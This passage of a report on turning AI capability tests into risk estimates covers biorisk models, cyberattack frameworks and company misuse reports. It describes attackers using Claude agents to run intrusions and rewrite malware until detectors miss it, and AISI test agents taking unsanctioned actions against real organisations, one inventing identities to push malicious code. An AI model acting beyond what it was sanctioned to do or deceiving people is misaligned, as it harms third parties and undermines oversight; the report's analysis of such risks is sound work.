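But his own estimate of the average is 2.5 million. The two differ because his yearly death figures are medians, the middle results of his simulations, and a few enormous epidemics pull the average far above the median. Multiplying the central estimates by 2.5 million gives about 3,800 deaths a year without the AI system and 28,000 with it, an increase of roughly 24,000. Expected harm is an average, so on the report's own inputs the headline is probably too low by at least half.

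### Which assumptions drive the answer?

If only the trial result changed, raising science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase to 1.1%. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that the AI system would also help PhDs and people without science degrees, and that more people would try if success looked more likely. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial would not have tested them. Without the assumed increase in attempts, the chance would reach 0.68%.

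The next table starts from the estimate of 3,800 deaths a year without the new AI system. In each row, one input moves from the bottom to the top of Righetti's 90% range for all three groups together, while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Expected deaths per year | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try | 410 to 41,000 | 100 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 150 to 15,000 | 100 |
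| Laboratory success | 820 to 11,000 | 13 |
| Number of people | 1,200 to 9,600 | 8 |
| Chance of becoming an epidemic | 1,900 to 7,700 | 4 |
| Practical success outside the laboratory | 2,200 to 7,000 | 3 |

An estimate of harm depends most on how many people want to start an epidemic and how many would die in one. No capability evaluation measures either number. Laboratory success, which an uplift trial can measure, ranks third and matters much less, so even a perfect trial would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

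Righetti also varied inputs in pairs and found that two changes can raise expected deaths much more together than separately. Raising only graduates' laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to attack to 1 in a million left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both took the figure above 100,000, because each additional person able to attack was also far more likely to try.

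In his more extreme scenario, AI or other tools also help to identify a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because the average epidemic is four times as deadly.

Righetti may have exaggerated the risk by applying the imagined trial's full 10-point gain to all attackers. Participants in the trial work for three months, but he estimated from past plots and a survey that only 32% of attackers who put in one month of work would last for three, and 8% for a year. If the AI system helped only those who lasted three months, a 10-point gain in the trial would be a gain of about 3 points among all attackers, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7%. He also reads the evidence as showing that a model has to speed attackers up a great deal before it matters, since most of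 them give up early.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft in March and April 2025. They gave a range for every input, saw the formula's result, and could then override it. Their median estimates were that the AI system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

All eleven had read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own figures, so their apparent agreement with him is weaker evidence than a separate survey of people who had not seen his estimates. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. By Righetti's account, their median was about 0.3%, rising to about 2% in the most comparable scenario. He suspects his own figure is lower partly because he left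 out laboratory accidents.

The medians do not show how widely the estimates differed. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. The six experts on their own thought the AI system would triple the chance of an epidemic, from 0.2% to 0.6%, yet their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These medians can come from different people, so they need not be consistent with each other.

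A better biology test would settle very few of the reviewers' doubts and disagreements. Several doubted that someone good at the science would also be good at the practical side of an attack. Three declined to assume that AI would make more people want to try, which one of them called too speculative. Another did not think an AI could solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. The reviewers also disagreed about whether scientific training makes people more or less likely to turn to terrorism.

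### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so researchers have far more records to work with, but they still have to explain why attackers would adopt a new capability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that cyber tests cover only part of a risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives partial evidence about its frequency, but no evidence about the damage.

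Their framework adds the missing factors, adoption and damage. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

For example, the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sharp fall that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited the scammers.

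Suppose a gang can write 100 campaigns a month but has web addresses for only 10. A model that lets it write 1,000 would not increase the number it can run, while losing half the addresses would halve that number. A formula that multiplies separate gains would give the wrong result here, because the scarcest resource limits total output.

The emails may also have been the wrong thing to test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument that some scammers write obviously suspicious messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test that scores emails on how convincing they are measures a skill these scammers do not want.

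Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried out the framework on AI assistants that answer an attacker's technical questions. The models they tested complied with most of 100 realistic requests but were only moderately accurate. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the help gave attackers limited advantages. The requests left out some stages of an attack, including getting into a network and moving through it.

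That rating is out of date. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a company network for $168. Such an agent is cheap, can run many times in parallel and needs little from its user, so it meets three of the four conditions for adoption, at least for someone who can get past its safeguards. The only real doubt is about the fourth, whether it can avoid defences. The framework is much less dated than the case study, and applying it to today's agents would give a higher rating.

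Other researchers have started to quantify the steps of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a scenario in which criminals install malware on a large corporation's systems. The scenario has six parts, from the number of attackers to the economic damage. Experts used benchmark results to estimate the chance of success at one step, so calculating the total risk would still require estimates of the other parts.

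*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers whole attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into broad tactics. The researchers chose the tactics relevant to each scenario and asked experts about those, accepting less accuracy so that the questions would be simpler. They had considered mapping every route through a typical network, but no single network represents the rest, data on specific networks are sparse, and the number of expert judgements needed might be unmanageable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the general approach.

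Estimating each step of an attack separately can mislead if a model improves several steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, so the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If a model raises one step to 90%, the attack succeeds about 11% of the time, but if it raises all four to 90%, the attack succeeds about 66% of the time. Someone who used the benchmark for one step and held the others fixed would estimate that the model made the attack nearly twice as likely to succeed, when it had made it about ten times as likely.

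### Rare failures among millions of requests

The share of harm that safeguards prevent is one input a company can estimate for itself, but small tests miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 100,000, a test with 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of producing one. A million requests from real users would almost certainly produce several.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate rare failures from a small test. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses today might succeed on another try. The researchers estimated how likely each request was to produce the harmful answer, even if it never did so in the test. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the set of requests grows.

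They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the most dangerous requests, the highest score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests:

highest score among *n* requests = c + k × log *n*

They fitted the constants c and k to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to a larger number of requests. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000. The worst of 10,000 would then get one about once in 465 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A test that found no harmful answers can therefore still warn of harmful answers when the model receives many more requests.

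The researchers tried this on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

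Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is still a wide margin for a safety decision. The average error for the worst request was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more.

The method also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues used requests that an AI had written in advance, whereas a determined attacker reads each refusal and changes approach. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how often ordinary misuse will produce a harmful answer than how long a skilled attacker would need to get one. It predicts only harmful answers, and most people who get one will never carry out an attack.

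### What no single lab can measure

To estimate how many people would try to start an epidemic, Righetti had to rely on comparisons. Historical cases of people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He also used the rate of plots against American presidents, which is about eight times higher. The experts and superforecasters in the survey gave far higher figures for biology PhDs, from 1 to 100 per million. He thought some of them had misread the question, so he treated their answers as an upper limit. Using even the bottom of that range would nearly triple his estimate of today's risk.

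Public records also omit plots that police quietly stopped or plotters abandoned. Only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Attackers' interests also change, so an average over past decades can be a poor guide to the next few years. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

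Estimates of uplift also depend on what attackers would have done without the model. Many could turn to conventional explosives, which are easier to use and do far less damage than an epidemic. If the model leads one of these attackers to spend a year failing to make a virus instead, it may prevent an attack. If it enables the attacker to make the virus, it replaces a smaller harm with a far larger one. An uplift trial can't distinguish these cases because it gives everyone the same task.

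The attacker may also have other AI models to choose from. AISI found that open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber by 4 to 7 months, depending on the type of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered two open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it only matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI ran fewer of the longer tests, so it considers that comparison weaker evidence.

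Safeguards barely hindered the tests. One model occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. At lower cost, the same attacker can afford more attempts, which raises a second input in the formula.

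The time before an equally capable open-weight model appears limits how much harm one company's safeguards can prevent. Suppose a company blocks every misuse of its new model, and such an open-weight model appears six months later. Over two years, the company has prevented at most a quarter of the harm that models at this level could add, so counting all of that harm as prevented would make an estimate at least four times too high. The six months could still be very valuable if defenders used them to fix software or prepare vaccines.

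The size of the gap may change. AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. It also warned against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the same delay may not hold for biology. As open-weight models get closer to closed ones, a company's marginal risk becomes harder to define because, as Zhang notes, measuring it requires a baseline that developers share, which is difficult to establish.

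### Are such estimates falsely precise?

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for nuclear power and aerospace. They broke a disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each one and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that this approach assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. That is harder with misuse, because an attacker can study the safety report and choose a different way to cause harm.

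*Dark Speculation* (2025) objects more generally that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. A figure such as 1.0% a year then suggests knowledge that nobody has. One of Righetti's reviewers similarly worried that a long chain of estimates would compound any errors.

Experience can't correct the figures quickly either. The chance of seeing no epidemic attack in 25 years is 96% if the true chance of an attack is 0.15% a year, and still 78% if it is 1% a year. So 25 years without an attack would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions, and no event has settled which of them was right.

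These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but weaker reasons to prefer a rating in words. Whoever writes "low" has also judged how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much harm would follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's framework imply a ranking by probability and severity, but that OpenAI gives almost no detail on how it estimated either. The review scored OpenAI's risk modelling method at 9% and recommended publishing explicit estimates. A critic can challenge Righetti's figure of 0.03 per million, look up where it came from and recalculate the result, which isn't possible with a rating of "low".

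Explicit numbers also show which conclusions are more secure. In Righetti's main scenario, the risk of an epidemic rises about sevenfold. That ratio stays the same whatever the average death toll, because the same death toll multiplies the risk before and after the increase. It also stays the same if attackers in every group are ten times as common as he thought. The sevenfold increase is therefore more secure than the estimate of 12,000 deaths, but a company can't weigh the cost of a safeguard against a ratio alone.

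*Dark Speculation* proposes combining the two approaches. Some people write detailed scenarios of what could go wrong, others estimate the probability and losses for each, and they repeat the process as new scenarios emerge. This should catch more of the routes to harm that a formula leaves out, but it can't show that the list of scenarios is complete.

Even a very uncertain estimate can be enough for a decision. Righetti valued each death at $8.75 million, which puts the added harm at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that prevented half of that harm would be worth $5 billion a year even at the bottom of the range, so it would be worth having at a cost of $1 billion. If it cost $50 billion, the decision would depend largely on a guess about how many people want to start an epidemic.

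## What does observed misuse show that tests cannot?

AI companies learn something about how many attackers there are and what they want from the people they catch misusing their models, and tests cannot measure either. CSET classes this evidence as observed use. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes in detail operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

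The people behind these operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of illicit distillation, a covert attempt to copy a model's abilities into another model.

### Two cyber campaigns

In one case, a Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of its work. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers associated with the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 ministries, embassies, defence companies and other organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

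Claude helped the group set up phishing sites, ran commands inside victims' networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group also had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. People chose the targets, but otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

GPT-6 Astra barely improved on Irregular's evasion tasks, but this case shows that an attacker can work around that weakness by testing malware against security products in private until a version gets through. Getting past a product's detection rules is easier than staying hidden from a security team watching the network, so the case does not show how a model would do against active defenders.

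The other case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment not to publish it. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

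The affiliates typically gave Claude a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen password. Claude then examined the network, wrote and ran scripts, and kept working until it finished. The affiliates often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

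Anthropic concludes that the main danger at present is speed and scale across whole operations, more than new exploits. Most of the attacks began with stolen passwords, phishing or unpatched systems. Two other cases in the same report are partial exceptions. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and broke into at least four sites that way. The activist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets in all, so the new flaw may account for only some of the damage.

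### Biological research with two possible uses

The five biological cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful, in a grant application involving a military institute | Anthropic's filters blocked the request |
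| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and got mostly clerical help |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules that might lead to painkillers or to incapacitating agents | The filters largely let the work proceed |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | The filters largely let the work proceed, and the researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague |

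All of this work could help scientists develop vaccines or medicines, and some of it could also help someone make a weapon. The researchers hid their locations or used resellers that did so for them. This does not show that they meant harm, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries and a scientist with peaceful aims would have had to do the same. Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, which it could do without deciding what the research was for.

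Asking the scientists might not settle the question either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic science or defence work.

The users in these cases were working virologists with funding and equipment, unlike those in most laboratory trials, such as the beginners in the eight-week trial. They also wanted help with grant applications, data analysis and editing, which virology question sets do not measure. Finishing a grant application in an hour instead of weeks might bring a project forward, but nobody has measured whether it does.

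The filters had a similar gap because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, not to block experts working on new toxins. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Someone still has to decide which scientists qualify. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun objects to companies making such judgements for society without democratic oversight.

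Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Righetti's model leaves out state programmes, and this figure cannot fill that gap. Anthropic takes its cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, but says they do not show that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

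### What Google and OpenAI have reported

Google's findings on cyberattacks broadly agree with Anthropic's. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to work faster on reconnaissance, phishing and malware. The May update added that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

The May update also reported the first case in which Google believes criminals used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. They planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them in time. The exploit bypassed a second login check, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

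By November, Google was reporting much more automation. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes tools that gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, but still succeeded. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one AI framework, without human input, attacked flaws that already had patches. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another case, in which attackers used agents to plan, build and run a password-stealing campaign in less than six hours.

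These attacks suggest that an AI system does not have to be good at hiding to be useful to criminals. If a victim has no one watching the alarms, or the theft is over before anyone responds, the traces the system leaves only help investigators afterwards.

OpenAI's threat reports from June, August and October 2026 cover influence operations, so they are less relevant to cyber and biological risk. But they show that a model's writing ability can reveal little about a campaign's effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that was built around a fake think tank and seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Another Russian front, described by Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, relied for much of its published research on local employees who apparently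 did not know whom they were working for. These campaigns lacked readers, and better writing would not necessarily have attracted them.

### Do the tests measure what attackers are short of?

Many cyber tests measure whether a model can do something difficult, such as turning a flaw into a working attack. But the attackers in Anthropic's cases gained most from having a model do a lot of fairly ordinary work.

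The time a model saves a criminal can depend heavily on which step it speeds up. Suppose a criminal spends 40 hours on each victim, with 2 hours for breaking in and 38 for exploring the network, sorting the data and demanding money. A model that made the break-in ten times faster would cut the total to 38.2 hours, so the criminal could attack about 5% more victims. A model that made everything else ten times faster would cut the total to 5.8 hours, enough time to attack almost seven times as many victims.

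In the expected-harm formula, this gain appears as more attempts per actor. A trial that gives each participant one task and records whether they succeed would not measure it. If one attack in twenty succeeded with or without the model, the uplift ratio U would be 1, even though the criminal was completing nearly seven times as many attacks.

Cyber ranges come closer, because evaluators can record how long a whole attack takes and what it costs, as AISI did for Zero Energy. But a range does not show how many victims one person can handle at once or how easily they can turn stolen data into money. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and arranged the sale or extortion.

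Ranges also measure how much a model can do alone, which is an imperfect guide to the harm it can do when a person directs it. Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report came from operations that a human directed at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, yet criminals working with Opus models broke into real companies. Some of the criminals may have used later, stronger versions, but a person can also help a model past the point where it would have failed in a test.

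Exploit tests still matter, because attackers could only use the models they had, and those models may not have been good enough to produce many new exploits. Astra was far better than its predecessor at exploiting unknown flaws, so the lack of new exploits among users of weaker models is poor evidence about what criminals would do with a model like Astra. They may continue to prefer stolen passwords, as Sanabria's explanation for the quiet summer would suggest, or they may start using new flaws once these become easy to exploit.

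### What one company's records leave out

A case appears in Anthropic's report only if the attacker used Claude and Anthropic detected the misuse and chose to publish the case. The company says it picked the most notable and novel cases and that these are not typical of misuse.

Readers therefore cannot work out from the report how common any kind of misuse is. In most of the cyber cases, for instance, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Suppose 900 misusers ask simple questions and 100 run autonomous agents. If a company published 1 in 100 of the first group and 1 in 5 of the second, its report would have 9 simple cases and 20 with agents. More than two thirds of the published cases would involve agents, although only a tenth of the misusers used them. Google's remark about research and troubleshooting suggests that published cases may in fact differ greatly from typical ones.

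Attackers can also divide their work between companies. Google found the criminals' exploit for an unknown flaw even though it does not think they used Gemini, its own model. The platform behind the chikungunya request later began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In a fraud case, a China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, while models from other providers handled images and suggested replies. No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app.

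Some misuse leaves a misleading record or none at all. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer does not appear in any AI company's logs. Someone who uses a stolen access key looks, at first, like the customer who owns it. The activist who attacked WordPress sites ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys. Careless attackers are probably also easier to catch. The French-speaking ShinyHunters operator exposed one of his own servers and several of his access keys.

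Anthropic sees the beginning of an operation better than its results. It can read a plan or a stolen file that passes through Claude, but it usually has to learn what happened next from victims, journalists or other companies. In some cases, it has only the attackers' claims about what they achieved.

### Uplift without a control group

In these cases, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. This is closer than a test score to the quantity that matters. But Anthropic observed each attacker only with AI, so it had to estimate what they would have done without it.

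It judged that several of the campaigns would have needed teams of skilled operators a year earlier. This is most plausible for the lone activist, who also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen personal records. It is less clear for the Russian espionage group, which probably had skilled staff already, or for ShinyHunters, which is known for large thefts. Without AI, these two groups might have attacked many of the same victims more slowly.

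A rise in attacks after a group starts using AI would not be conclusive either, because the group might have recruited more people or bought new stolen passwords at the same time. Investigators could compare similar groups that adopted AI at different times, but the early adopters might be more ambitious groups that would have grown faster anyway.

Random assignment in the laboratory trials lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the model, but the volunteers are not attackers. Anthropic observed real attackers, though it cannot say as confidently what the model changed.

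### Why is there no reported misuse of the strongest models?

Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work. If they work well, the company should find little or no serious misuse. It should also find little if the safeguards are poor but few criminals can get access, since Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. And it would find none if skilled attackers used the models undetected. An empty record would fit all three explanations, so we couldn't tell from it which is right.

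If Anthropic catches no groups misusing its strongest models, how reassuring that is depends on the share of such groups it can detect. If each group had an independent 50% chance of being caught, Anthropic would still have a 6% chance of missing all of them if there were four. If each had a 1 in 20 chance, it would have a 5% chance of missing all of them even if there were 58. Anthropic has not published a detection rate that would let outsiders tell which case is closer to the truth.

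Fable and Mythos had also been available for less time. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in Anthropic's February risk report, so Fable and Mythos could have been in use for only part of the period from December to August. Fable's filters also pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so the records could list a criminal who chose Fable 5 as having misused an Opus model.

Other evidence gives each explanation some support. The bird flu researcher worked only with Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic attributes this to the filters on the stronger ones. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, and all failed, which suggests that access controls stopped at least one determined group. On the other side, Anthropic did not notice the contractors' unfiltered use of Mythos Preview until an outsider tipped it off.

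Records of misuse would be more informative if they included failed attempts. Many blocked requests from known criminals would suggest that the safeguards were preventing misuse, whereas very few attempts would suggest limited access or a lack of interest. If investigators later traced attacks that Anthropic had not flagged to the strongest models, that would be evidence of missed detection.

### Test agents that attacked real targets

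In July 2026, AI agents in cyber tests acted against real organisations without anyone asking them to. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Later that month, AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

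The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs used Mythos 5, about 21% of that model's 43 runs. This is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

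OpenAI (2026) describes a separate incident at Irregular, where a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The test's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model exploited a basic weakness in that website, apparently mistaking the site for part of the test.

These incidents are direct evidence that some skills in cyber tests work on live systems and can reach people the evaluators never meant to involve. But no one set out to misuse the models, and the agents at AISI and Irregular had reduced safeguards. The incidents therefore do not help estimate how many people will attempt an attack, or how often they would get past the protections on a public model.

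## Can anyone outside the lab check the inference?

To check how a company got from its test to its risk rating, an outsider needs the test questions and marking rules, a description of the elicitation, the threshold and the reason for it, the threat model, and evidence on how well the safeguards work. Companies publish part of this, show more to selected reviewers and withhold the rest.

| What an outsider needs | What companies have published | What they tend to withhold |
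|---|---|---|
| Test items and marking rules | Public benchmarks, and short descriptions of private tests | Private questions, and the marking scheme for Anthropic's planning trial |
| Elicitation | Some budgets and tools | Enough detail to judge whether a better method would raise the score |
| Threshold and its reason | OpenAI's thresholds for its biology tests and how it consulted experts; Anthropic's uplift multiples | Where Anthropic's multiples came from |
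| Threat model | General descriptions of the attackers | Specific routes to a weapon |
| Safeguards | Refusal rates, bounty payments and some failures | Working jailbreaks and users' conversations |

A missing detail can make a published result hard to interpret. For the Claude Opus 4 planning trial, Anthropic gave a fivefold uplift as the level of "significant additional risk". The control group had scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that this threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme. Anthropic said its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model, but readers could not tell where the thresholds came from, so they could not check what the trial's result implied about risk.

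### Why companies withhold evidence

Some secrecy is necessary. Detailed questions about weapons could show an attacker which steps matter, and a published jailbreak would help people misuse the model until the company fixed it. Published questions can also end up in training data.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, which covers the risk that a model undermines the organisation using it, gives two reasons for removing text. The text might directly increase the risk of misuse, or it might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic said it would show some outside reviewers the full text and ask whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version.

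When a lab shares information privately with a reviewer, the public benefits only if the reviewer reports whether the unpublished material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that METR cut no information important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but if they do, they know that the published argument is nearly complete.

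Security does not explain every omission. Ho and Berg found that companies often left out details that seem of little use to an attacker, such as which elicitation methods they used and who did the red-teaming.

### What eight labs disclosed about biology tests

Ho and Berg wrote their June 2025 review for Epoch AI, a research group. They read the documents that eight developers had published with their models. They counted a model as evaluated if the developer gave at least a line or two about its biology tests and results.

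Anthropic disclosed the most, with ten biology evaluations for Opus 4. OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models, in less detail, and Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed even less. For the other four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek), Ho and Berg found no information about whether anyone had tested for biological risk.

Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They were the only tests that outsiders could understand well and compare between companies. But models already scored near the top on most of the public sets, and some of these had little to do with a real attack. In one common test, the model has to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct version.

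Outsiders therefore knew most about the tests that could provide little new information. The more realistic tests were private, and each company ran its own. For example, outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although Ho and Berg considered the model about as capable as Opus 4.

The reviewers concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. The review is now eighteen months old, and OpenAI's account of Astra addresses some of the reviewers' criticisms by giving each test's score and threshold and explaining how the company chose the threshold. This lets outsiders dispute the thresholds without seeing the dangerous questions.

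### How much the safety frameworks commit companies to

A company's safety framework should let outsiders predict what it will do with a test result. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

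Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

Risk analysis is the part of the scoring that bears most directly on the inference from tests to harm. The SaferAI researchers wanted companies to state how much risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity. Companies should then set a safeguard target for each capability threshold and use a risk model to explain why meeting the target keeps the risk below the limit. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and the combined best practice reached only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from older industries but may still have to develop methods for analysing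 AI risk.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, an outsider who accepted all of a company's evidence still could not tell whether a "low" risk was low enough. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to show that a company broke a commitment. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

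The scores cover only written commitments. A company could model risks carefully without having promised to, or make that promise and ignore it. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, so its 34% applies to an earlier version.

### What outside testers can examine

Outside testers can check whether a company has underestimated its model. Anthropic (2026) names the UK AISI, CAISI and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. The company gives outside evaluators access through its API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model. Where possible, it uses a setting that stops it from storing the content, which helps testers keep their questions private. But a tester with ordinary API access does not have the model's weights, and needs the company's help to remove refusals or retrain the model.

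SecureBio runs its own tests and builds tests for companies to use. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's 2025 work as an attempt to move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. SecureBio helped develop several of the virology evaluations that Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's page *SecureBio*. An outside designer makes it harder for a company to choose questions that suit it. But the company can still run a well-designed test with weak elicitation, and the designer might never find out.

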